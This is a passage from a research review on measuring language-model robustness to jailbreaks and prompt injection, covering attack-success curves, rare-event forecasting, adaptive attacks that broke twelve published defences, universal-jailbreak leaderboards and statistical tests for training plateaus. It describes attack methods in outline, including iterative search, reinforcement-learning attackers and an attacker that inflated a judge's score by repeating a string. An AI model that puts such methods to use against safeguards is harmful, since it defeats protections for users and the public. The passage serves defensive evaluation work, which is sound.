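Biroli's results don't rule out a genuine minimum under stronger attacks, because they don't cover the optimised text that produced the crossover in the other study. Under either explanation, a stronger attack should produce an earlier crossover. Repeating the other study with many more requests would help distinguish the explanations. If the crossover moved to larger k as the set of requests grew, the finite set would be the likely cause. If it didn't move, the minimum would probably be genuine.

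An extrapolated ASR is more likely to make a model look too safe than too weak, which may matter more to a developer than the exact formula. If the exponent rises with k, a forecast that keeps it fixed will tend to predict too few successes. Nine of the 12 main predictions by Feng and colleagues were too low, two were too high and one was exact. The 2024 forecasts were also too low where the ASR was high.

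### Forecasting the weakest point

At large k, ASR@k depends on the most resistant requests, because attacks have already succeeded on the others. A developer may also want to know how vulnerable the least resistant request is likely to be among the many thousands that users will send.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this from a much smaller test. Their method has four steps:

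1. Estimate p_i for each test request and convert it to a score, −log(−log p_i), which rises with p_i.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one note the share of requests that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
4. Extend the line to a rarer share, such as one in 90,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a p_i of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a p_i of one in 10,000. The line then predicts a p_i of about 0.2% for the worst in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests would probably have found no harmful answers.

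Jones and colleagues tried this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p_i among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the top ten.

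Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate without generating any answers. A model could give the same help in many other words, so those probabilities understate the chance of getting harmful help. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that suggests harmful content, though it can also appear in harmless answers. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

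The forecast depends entirely on ten requests, so a slightly different test set can change it considerably. It also assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests, which may be reasonable for ordinary users but isn't for attackers who adapt.

Small risks add up over many requests. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of drawing harmful help, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

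### Measuring very small probabilities

These forecasts need estimates of p_i, and sampling is an expensive way to get them when p_i is tiny. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard statistical technique for rare events. They altered the model's internal activations to create a less safe version, sampled answers from that version, and corrected for the difference:

estimated p_i = average of [h × (probability under the original ÷ probability under the unsafe version)]

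Here h is 1 if the judge classifies the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely to generate counts as a thousandth of a success. The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's parameters, and any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the estimate.

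The estimates also showed that p_i can depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, with no attempt at a jailbreak. Rewording one request to Phi-4 raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A low p_i for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request when it is worded differently.

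They then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest p_i among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both groups. Predicting the risk from new topics would be harder.

Other methods have estimated much smaller probabilities, though so far on simpler problems. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model's parameters to make a rare output more common, then applied the same kind of correction. They estimated probabilities down to one in a billion on two small models. They chose events that were easy to check, such as whether particular tokens appeared, rather than harmful advice, so that they would have reliable true values for comparison.

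*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare-event probabilities without access to a model's parameters, by moving step by step towards prompts that produce more extreme answers. The paper measures excessively long or repetitive answers, whose severity a program can score. The method may be harder to apply to refusals, because a refusal gives little indication of how close the model came to complying.

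### What training does to the curve

Extra safety training can change p_i for some requests and not for others. In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful requests, 90 typical requests start with a p_i of 1% and ten weak ones start with a p_i of 50%. One training run lowers p_i to 0.01% for the typical requests but doesn't change it for the weak ones. Another lowers p_i to 1% for the weak requests but doesn't change it for the typical ones.

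| Checkpoint | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.9% | 18.6% | 67.1% | 100.0% |
| Typical requests improved | 5.0% | 10.1% | 10.9% | 18.6% |
| Weak requests improved | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 100.0% |

With one attempt per request, better robustness on the typical requests looks like a plateau. A drop from 5.9% to 5.0% on 100 requests is well within the noise, even though the training made 90 of those requests a hundred times harder to break. With 1,000 attempts, improvements on the weak requests don't show up, because the attacker still breaks every request and ASR@k stays at 100%.

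Whether it is more valuable to fix the weak requests or improve the typical ones depends partly on how many attempts an attacker gets. If the model's provider blocks users after a few harmful requests, ASR@1 may be close to what an attacker can achieve, and fixing the weak requests helps most. If anyone can download the model and query it without limit, the success rates for 100 or 1,000 attempts are more relevant. However, improving the typical requests leaves the weak ones unchanged, so an attacker who would be satisfied with any one of the ten weak requests still succeeds half the time on the first try.

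*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) gives measured curves for Llama 2 7B after different kinds of training, using the same type of attack as the 2024 study. The last row shows continuous adversarial training, which attacks the numerical form of the prompt during training instead of its words.

| Version | ASR@1,200 | ASR@2,400 | ASR@4,800 | ASR@7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 91.4% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
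| Refusal training | 40.7% | 53.3% | 57.8% | 58.0% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 17.3% | 19.2% | 21.5% | 22.0% |

The gap between the two trained versions grew from 23 points at 1,200 attempts to 36 points at 7,200. Refusal training seems to have left more requests with a per-attempt success probability (p_i) of around one in a few thousand, and attacks on these requests succeeded as the number of attempts grew. A test with a few dozen attempts would have missed most of these requests.

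Biroli's measurements show how similar two models can look in the middle of the distribution while differing at the end. The fitted values imply that the median request had a p_i of about 5% on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 6% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But only about 0.3% of requests on the Qwen model had a p_i below 1%, compared with roughly 16% on the Llama model. A persistent attacker would therefore exhaust the Qwen model's resistance much sooner. (This doesn't rank the models, because Biroli adjusted the strength of the noise separately for each.)

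A developer can look for these differences by estimating p_i for the same requests before and after training and comparing individual requests as well as the averages. If the typical requests improve but a few weak ones don't, the training data may lack examples like the weak ones. Such examples should have produced some of the strongest updates if they had been included, because the model was still getting the weak requests wrong half the time.

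## What adaptive attacks and red teams find after tests show near-zero success

Repeating one kind of attack thousands of times measures a model's resistance to that attack. An attacker who studies the defence and changes methods may do much better. Researchers have tried this on models and defences with a near-zero attack success rate (ASR) in earlier tests, and they have usually succeeded.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

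*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested new attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Earlier evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Nasr and colleagues used existing basic methods, but put more effort into them than earlier testers had and adapted them to each defence. Each attack proposes a prompt, scores the target's response, keeps the best attempts and uses them to write the next ones. In one version, reinforcement learning improves the attacking model during this process. They gave this model the methods section of the paper describing the defence, and it made five tries in each of 32 sessions per example. In another version, a language model rewrites earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

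Three of the 12 defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Against Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, the ASR on HarmBench requests reached 100%. The other two, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, target prompt injection. The attack on StruQ worked in every case, although it only had to make the model print a chosen phrase. Meta-SecAlign's reported ASR was 2% on a static test, and the adaptive search raised it to 96%.

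Nasr and colleagues blame training on weak or ready-made attacks, which they argue doesn't carry over to new ones, as earlier work on image classifiers had found. They think training gives meaningful robustness only if it searches for new attacks as it goes, and then only against the kinds of attack it searches for. One of their own results complicates this view, because the reinforcement learning attacker got past the prompt injection detector Data Sentinel every time, even though Data Sentinel was trained with a min-max objective, the idea behind adversarial training.

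The results for Meta-SecAlign, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.3-70B, suggest that the fine-tuning had some benefit. Nasr and colleagues attacked both models on AgentDojo, a test in which a model uses tools to carry out office and travel tasks while an attacker hides instructions in the material it reads.

| | Llama-3.3-70B | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, static attack | 35% | 5% |
| ASR, adaptive search of up to 800 queries | 100% | 96% |
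| Median queries to first success | 14 | 37 |

The static test shows a sevenfold improvement, the adaptive ASR shows almost none, and the search typically needed about 2.6 times as many queries to break the fine-tuned model. That is a small gain against a determined attacker, but it means robustness has not plateaued. The median query count leaves out the few scenarios that the search never broke, so it slightly understates the gain. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. An ASR near 100% under those conditions can't show whether more training would have made the attacks harder.

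An attack can also plateau. The attacker trained against Data Sentinel made almost no progress at first, then found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly refined them. Stopping the test early would have given an attack success rate near zero. The search attack usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and Nasr and colleagues suspect that several independent searches would work better than one long search.

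### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants and the automated search attacked the same 29 combinations of model, defence and task. At least one participant succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each combination and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 combinations, the best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The participants' combined 100% therefore seems to come mostly from having many people with different ideas, and one or two hired red-teamers are unlikely to match it.

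Participants defeated every challenge in the competition, though most submissions failed. In one challenge, GPT-5 Mini had a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded. The success rate also depends on who takes part. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 9.3% without a filter called PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A filter that only blocks suspicious text shouldn't make the model easier to attack, so the difference probably came from the participants.

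Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers treat resistance to automated attacks as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and avoid designing defences to beat those particular attacks. They want companies to use human red teams who know the details of the defence. They also want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves first, then release the code and make it easy for others to try. They warn against relying on automated judges, because an attacker optimising for a high score may fool the judge. Their own attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score against StruQ without revealing much about the defence.

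### How much later turns add

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) is a benchmark of 21 scenarios, each giving an attacking model 15 rounds to make an AI agent misbehave. The attacker sees the agent's earlier responses, but the agent remembers nothing from one round to the next. The attack success rate was between 0% and 1% when only the first round counted, and between 8.3% and 19.0% over all 15 rounds.

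Some of that increase would have happened without any adaptation. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 will succeed 14% of the time. Repetition alone can't produce more than that from an average of 1%, because ASR@k is highest when every scenario is equally vulnerable. The top result of 19.0% is higher, which suggests that seeing the agent's responses helped. But the evidence is weak because Jain and colleagues ran 945 attacks, or 315 per defending model. A first-turn ASR of 1% is therefore only about three successes, and the true rate could be close to 3%. A comparison with 15 attempts by an attacker that sees no responses would separate the effect of adaptation from that of repetition.

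Models with similar average ASRs can also differ widely in individual scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had overall ASRs of 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. With 15 runs per model, chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap this wide in a single comparison, but the gap may be exaggerated because Jain and colleagues selected it from 21 scenarios. The models' rankings agreed only slightly from one scenario to the next (0.21 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). An extra round of fine-tuning could therefore improve robustness in one scenario and reduce it in another while the average stays flat.

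Results also depend on which attacking model is used. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone. A developer who always tests with the same attacking model may stop finding new attacks long before they have found all of the target model's weaknesses.

### A large search with static attacks

The FAR.AI leaderboard tested many static attacks instead of a few adaptive ones. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

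Testing every combination on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If it worked on at least half of the requests in a domain, they tried it on 24 new ones from that domain. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. A combination that passed the 75% threshold on the full set counted as a universal jailbreak.

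| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-built | Average spend per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. Both kinds of attack worked best in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weak points more reliably rather than found new ones. Random search may therefore be a reasonable way to find a model's weak points, but its success rate badly underestimates how vulnerable the model is.

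### How finding nothing became a price

The average spend in the table is the total cost of the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to an attacker who stops after finding one:

expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates

The attacker tests each combination on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. A combination that passes is tested on 95 more requests, for a total of 103. Suppose one combination in ten passes the first test, one in 100 is universal, and each attempt costs 5 cents. The average combination then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, and the attacker expects to try about 100 combinations to find a universal one. The expected cost before the correction is 100 × 17.5 × $0.05 = $87.50. The correction raises this cost if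 the successful combinations are mostly variations on one idea, because the attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find.

There were no successes against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make the expected cost infinite, so Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to get the lower bound of $14,200. The bound applies to an attacker who draws combinations from the same pool. An attacker with a better method could spend less, as could a lucky one, because the bound is on the average cost.

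The domain that looks weakest can depend on how cost is calculated. For Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports an average spend of $24 per universal jailbreak in cyber, the cheapest domain by that measure. But for an attacker who stops after finding one universal jailbreak, it estimates a cost of $206 in cyber and $102 in chemistry. Both measures also depend on the provider's prices and the length of the answers, so a price cut would make an unchanged model look less robust. A developer comparing two checkpoints should count attempts instead of dollars.

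### What the leaderboard leaves out

Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that learn from the target's responses because running them against every request would have been too expensive. They note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to plateau. The leaderboard therefore does not show whether an adaptive attacker could find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or at what cost.

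Two results suggest that an adaptive attack could find a universal jailbreak. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Franco's adaptive search got harmful help from Fable 5 on 5.02% of requests, although succeeding on scattered requests is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol, with either the random or the expert-built attacks. But the UK AI Security Institute had developed one in six hours, The Decoder reports, and it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, so Timm and colleagues may have tested a stronger system. A configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version resisted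 attacks.

The leaderboard also shows that robustness can improve in one domain while it declines in others. Ten of the expert-built attacks were universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3, and none were against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more against it overall. A developer who looked only at the total, or only at biology, would have missed one of these changes. The improvement in biology is a little uncertain, because ten is a small share of 500 attacks and FAR.AI's judge misses a third of real biology jailbreaks.

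### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures robustness by how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, it had found one in every system it had tested, although the time needed had risen from 10 minutes for one system to more than 7 hours for another.

The times vary as much between topics as between systems. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. This makes it hard to identify a trend in the published figures. The 2025 figure of more than 7 hours is for biology and the 2026 figure of 6 hours for GPT-5.5 is for cyber attacks, so their similarity may not indicate a plateau.

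Expert time has an advantage over ASR, because it can keep rising for as long as the experts eventually succeed. But a single time is very noisy. Suppose an expert has the same chance of a breakthrough in every hour of work, and two checkpoints are equally robust. The chance that the second takes at least r times as long to break as the first is then

1 ÷ (1 + r)

By luck alone, the second checkpoint will take at least twice as long in a third of cases and at least 40 times as long in only about 2%. The institute's fortyfold difference is therefore probably real, but a developer who sees the time double after an extra round of fine-tuning has learned very little from one attack on each checkpoint. Experts also learn from earlier attacks, which could make a later checkpoint seem weaker than it is.

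### The model and the system around it

Most of these results are for whole systems. Timm and colleagues accessed every model through its provider's API, where filters and monitors may also have been running. They credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. The UK AI Security Institute credits safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes for newly found jailbreaks. Neither group measured how much each part contributed.

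The institute found that general ability, as measured by scores on a difficult science test, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. It attributes the differences mainly to the effort companies put into their defences, and notes that some monitors cover only one kind of misuse. Such a monitor could produce the pattern seen in Grok, an improvement in biology alone, even if the training had not changed.

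For a system that screens the model's answers, the ASR is a product:

system ASR = (share of attempts on which the model writes harmful help) × (share of those answers that the filter misses)

Suppose the model gives harmful help on 40% of attempts and the filter misses 1% of it, so the system's ASR is 0.4%. If more fine-tuning cuts the model's rate to 20%, the system's ASR falls to 0.2%. In a test with 1,000 attempts, that is a drop from about four successes to two, which could easily be chance. The developer therefore sees a plateau even though the fine-tuning has halved the model's failures.

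A developer can just as easily make the opposite mistake and credit the fine-tuning for a filter's improvement. If the fine-tuning has no effect, but a new output filter cuts the share of harmful answers it misses from 10% to 1%, the system's ASR still falls from 4% to 0.4%. An input filter hides even more about the model, because it can block a prompt before the model reads it.

Nasr and colleagues tested four filters with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their search reached an ASR of at least 90% against three of them. Against the fourth, PIGuard, it reached 71%, but the model completed 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. With filters, as with safety training, lowering the ASR may make the model less useful.

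Tests of a model's built-in safeguards come closer to measuring the effect of training. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) examined the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged, so whatever safety training the new version received had not fixed a known weakness. This is not evidence of a plateau, however, because the training may never have included that jailbreak.

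To test whether fine-tuning has stopped helping, a developer could save the model before and after the extra training, switch off every filter and monitor, and give adaptive attackers the same budget against each version. The attackers should start afresh on both, because replaying attacks found on the old version would show only whether the training had blocked those attacks. If the new version takes more effort to break, the training is still working, even if the full system's attack success rate hasn't changed.

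The developer could then repeat the comparison with the filters on to see whether the improvement affects the finished product. Outside testers can run the first comparison if both versions are available to download. For a hosted model, they need the developer to provide both versions without the surrounding safeguards.

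## How to test whether a plateau is real

A developer can attack two checkpoints with the filters switched off to learn which one is harder to break. If the later checkpoint shows no improvement, that alone doesn't establish a plateau, because the test may be unable to detect an improvement, the training run may be unusual, or different data might still help. The procedure below checks for each of these before the developer stops training.

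### Settle the terms before looking at results

The developer should first write down which attackers the model has to resist, what resources they have, how to judge the model's answers, and how many harmless requests the model may refuse. Each of these choices can change the score more than a round of training does. Someone who makes them after seeing the results can usually find one version of the test in which the score has levelled off and another in which it is still falling.

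If the limit on over-refusal is 5%, a checkpoint that halves the ASR but refuses 9% of harmless lookalikes hasn't made acceptable progress.

It also helps to decide in advance what size of improvement is too small to matter, a threshold statisticians call an equivalence margin. If lowering the attack success rate from 3% to 2.8% wouldn't justify another round of training, a change of that size is compatible with a plateau.

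### Check that the score can still change

The next step is to run the test on models whose relative robustness is known. The weaker model can be an early checkpoint, and the stronger one might be a model that took expert attackers much longer to break. If the stronger model gets the same score as the current checkpoint, the test has probably reached its ceiling, so a flat curve can't show whether training is still improving robustness.

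A developer without a stronger model can imitate one by editing the current checkpoint's answers. Human reviewers confirm which answers are harmful, the developer replaces half of those with refusals, and the judge rescores the whole set. The attack success rate (ASR) should fall by about half. If it barely changes, most of the remaining "successes" are judging errors or harmless requests. This checks only the scoring, so the developer still needs to confirm that the attacks work on a weak model.

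### Compare checkpoints in several ways

The evaluation should use the same requests for every checkpoint, since otherwise one may score better only because its requests were easier. It should also cover several attempt budgets, such as one, ten and 100, because training can greatly lower the attack success rate over 100 attempts (ASR@100) while barely changing the rate for a single attempt (ASR@1).

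The developer should keep some attack families out of the training data to test whether robustness gains carry over to unfamiliar attacks. If results on these families guide the choice of training data, the model is indirectly trained on them and they become a weaker test. The developer should therefore keep at least one family unused until the final decision.

### How many requests a comparison needs

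Small differences in ASR take surprisingly large tests to detect. Suppose the true ASR is 4% at one checkpoint and 3% at the next, and the developer tests each on its own set of independent requests. The number of requests needed per checkpoint is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With p₁ = 0.04 and p₂ = 0.03, this gives

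7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 5,300

Many of the test sets described so far have between 100 and 400 requests. With 200 requests, the chance of detecting this difference is below 10%. Disguising each of the 200 requests in 25 ways produces 5,000 prompts, but they aren't independent.

Using the same requests for both checkpoints can make the test much smaller. Requests on which both succeed or both fail then cancel out, and only the share d on which the checkpoints differ adds noise. The formula becomes

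n ≈ 7.84 × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If the two checkpoints failed on unrelated requests, d would be about 6.8% and the test would still need 5,300 requests. But the two checkpoints usually fail on many of the same requests. If training fixed 1.5% of requests and broke 0.5%, d would be 2% and about 1,560 requests would be enough. In the best case, where training fixed 1% and broke none, the test would need about 780.

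The value of d is also worth reporting in its own right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 public comparisons between language models and versions compressed to use less memory. The share of test questions on which a model changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right was typically about five times the change in its overall accuracy. The two models had the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

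The same cancellation seen in compression can also flatten an attack success rate (ASR) curve during safety training. The requests that newly fail may then show what is wrong with the data.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A small test can miss a real difference. Suppose attacks succeed on 8 of 200 requests before extra training and on 6 of another 200 afterwards. The estimated improvement is 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to +4.6. The result is not significant, but it is compatible with the model having become noticeably worse or now resisting nearly all attacks.

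In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the true change is at least as large as the margin m, whereas in an ordinary significance test it is that there is no change. The usual method runs two one-sided tests, one against an improvement of m or more and one against a deterioration of m or more. At the 5% level, the checkpoints count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m. A developer who only wants to show that training has stopped helping can use the improvement test alone.

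If there is truly no difference, a paired equivalence test has 80% power with about

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × d ÷ m²

requests. For d = 2% and a margin of 1 point, that is about 1,700. Halving the margin quadruples the number to about 6,800. Singh uses 0.84 in place of 1.28, which gives only about 60% power when the true difference is zero, because the estimate can stray past the margin on either side. The published sample sizes should therefore be nearly 40% larger.

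The margin has to suit the attack success rate (ASR). If the ASR is 1.4% and the margin is 1 percentage point, training could eliminate more than two-thirds of the remaining successful attacks and still be judged to have plateaued. At low rates, it is safer to set the margin as a fraction of the current ASR.

A difference can also be real but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, treated differences of less than 10 points between the languages as negligible. Paired tests detected a difference for four models, but none was larger than 4.8 points. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin that the data support instead of choosing one. For safety training, a result such as "the last round lowered the attack success rate by at most 0.7 points" would let readers apply their own threshold.

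### Fit a curve with and without a limit

Comparing two checkpoints shows whether one round helped. With more checkpoints, a developer can ask whether the ASR is heading towards a limit above zero. If D is the amount of safety training, two simple candidates are

no limit: ASR = A × D^(−b)

limit: ASR = L + A × D^(−b)

The curve with a limit has the same form as the one Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to image classifiers. Because it has an extra constant, it always fits the existing points at least as well as the curve without a limit, so a better fit is weak evidence that the limit is real. A fairer test is to fit both curves to the earlier checkpoints and record their predictions for a later one before measuring it.

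The curve with a limit has three constants, so fitting it requires at least four earlier checkpoints, preferably with the training data doubling each time. If the curves' predictions are close together, the developer has to train for longer before the test can distinguish them. Repeating the fits on random resamples of the requests shows how often the same curve predicts best. A convincing limit still applies only to the attack and training data used, and part of the limit, L, may come from the judge's false positives.

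### What a single training run can show

All these tests treat the trained model as fixed, but repeating the same training recipe produces a slightly different model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this difference. The study started with 75 small models of 1 billion parameters each. An earlier project had pretrained three of them on each of 25 datasets, changing only the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data.

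Chang and colleagues then gave each model the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 disguised harmful requests and recorded how often the model failed to refuse each one. The table shows the correlation between two models' rates, corrected for sampling noise. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models' rates rose and fell together across the requests.

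| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Same pretraining data, different run | 0.811 |
| Different pretraining data | 0.779 |

Which jailbreaks worked depended much more on the pretraining run than on the pretraining data. Repeating a run from the same seed on other hardware gave models that correlated at only 0.844, because tiny differences in computation grow during training. The most effective of 91 attack templates stayed the most effective in 67% of model pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. A developer who moves a safety recipe to a newly pretrained model should search for attacks again instead of reusing the old ones.

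The choice of safety data mattered even more. For three of the pretrained models, Chang and colleagues replaced all 110,800 safety examples in the supervised stage with the same number from other public collections. Two models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data correlated at only 0.558. The finding that the pretraining run matters most therefore holds only when the later training stays the same.

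According to an automated judge, the average rate of non-refusal fell from 49% to 25% with no increase in the amount of safety data. But the judge had missed many refusals. Correcting for its errors with human labels gives roughly 26% before and 22% after, with wide margins of error, so the real improvement may have been small. This makes the result weaker evidence for changing the data before giving up on a method than the uncorrected rates suggest.

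The variation in the average rate between runs is the most useful result for judging a safety recipe. Changing only the order of the post-training examples produced a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. If a developer trains two equally good recipes once each on the same base model, the difference between them will have a standard deviation of √2 × 2.1, or about 3 points, so a gap of nearly 6 points could be chance. Testing more requests doesn't reduce this variation, because the models themselves differ. Training each recipe four times reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 1.5 points.

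These figures come from small models that failed to refuse about half the prompts, so the variation may be smaller for a model with an ASR of 3%. Successive checkpoints from one run may also differ less by chance because they share a starting point. However, a plateau could be specific to that run, so a developer should repeat at least the decisive part of the training before drawing conclusions about the recipe.

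### Try different data before blaming the method

If the attack success rate stays flat on a sensitive test, at several budgets and in repeated runs, the developer has shown that more of this data doesn't help. To find out whether the method has reached a limit, the developer can return to the checkpoint where progress stopped and train several branches from it, each with the same number of additional examples.

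One branch should use more of the old data as a control. The others might use examples that the current model gets wrong, new attack families, or refusals that begin partway through an answer. If one of these other branches improves robustness to held-out attacks and stays within the over-refusal limit, the old data was the problem. Lyu and colleagues found such a case, in which ordinary refusals made no difference but refusals starting at other points did.

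If none of the branches improves robustness, a real limit becomes more likely. However many branches fail, another dataset might still work, so the developer should say which kinds of data the conclusion covers.

### When to stop searching for new attacks

Testers also need to know when they have searched long enough. Software engineers face the same problem with fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of a rainforest, with each kind of program behaviour treated as a species. Testers can use the rare species found so far to roughly estimate how many remain undiscovered.

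The Good–Turing estimate makes this precise:

chance that the next input reveals a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) ÷ (inputs tested)

If 2,000 attempts on a model reveal 30 types of successful attack and six of those types appear only once, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new type is about 6/2,000, or 0.3%. This estimate is unreliable in small samples, and *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that a rule based on it alone can stop too early. Checking the estimate after every batch increases that risk, because the estimate will sometimes be low by chance.

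*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule that remains valid however often the developer checks the results. The rule works like a bet that the chance of a new failure type is below a threshold, such as 5%. In a simple version, the stake starts at 1. Each test multiplies the stake by 0.05 if it reveals a new failure type and by 1.05 if it doesn't.

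As long as the true chance that a test finds a new type of failure is 5% or more, the bettor gains nothing on average, and the probability that a stake starting at 1 ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A stake of 20 is therefore good evidence that the chance has fallen below 5%, no matter how many tests it took to get there. The stake reaches 20 after 62 tests in a row without a new type. New failures are common early in testing and would nearly wipe out the stake, so the full method spreads it over many starting times and bet sizes.

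Li and colleagues tested their rule on records of real people working with AI coding agents, which they had sorted into 538 types of failure. The rule required an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new type was below 10%. When an automated judge did most of the labelling, only 896 sessions needed a reliable label, but the total number of sessions rose to 8,943.

In simulated tests of self-driving cars, *WM-Cov* (2026) stops only when new situations and new failures have become rare and statistical uncertainty is small. In red-teaming, *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) checked whether its measurements had settled as more simulated patients talked to a chatbot. The measurements settled after about ten patients on average. But some settled after a single patient, typically because the harmful event they counted never occurred, so a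 measure of a rare harm can also look settled from the start.

Attackers who deliberately search for failures violate the main assumption behind these rules. Good–Turing treats tests as random draws from a fixed population, and the rule for coding agents needs inputs that match real use or differ from it in a known way. A jailbreaker looks for a rare input that works and then uses it every time, so an attack that random testing would find once in a million attempts may be widely copied within a week. The rules also give every type of failure equal weight, whether it helps someone write an insult or a bioweapon protocol.

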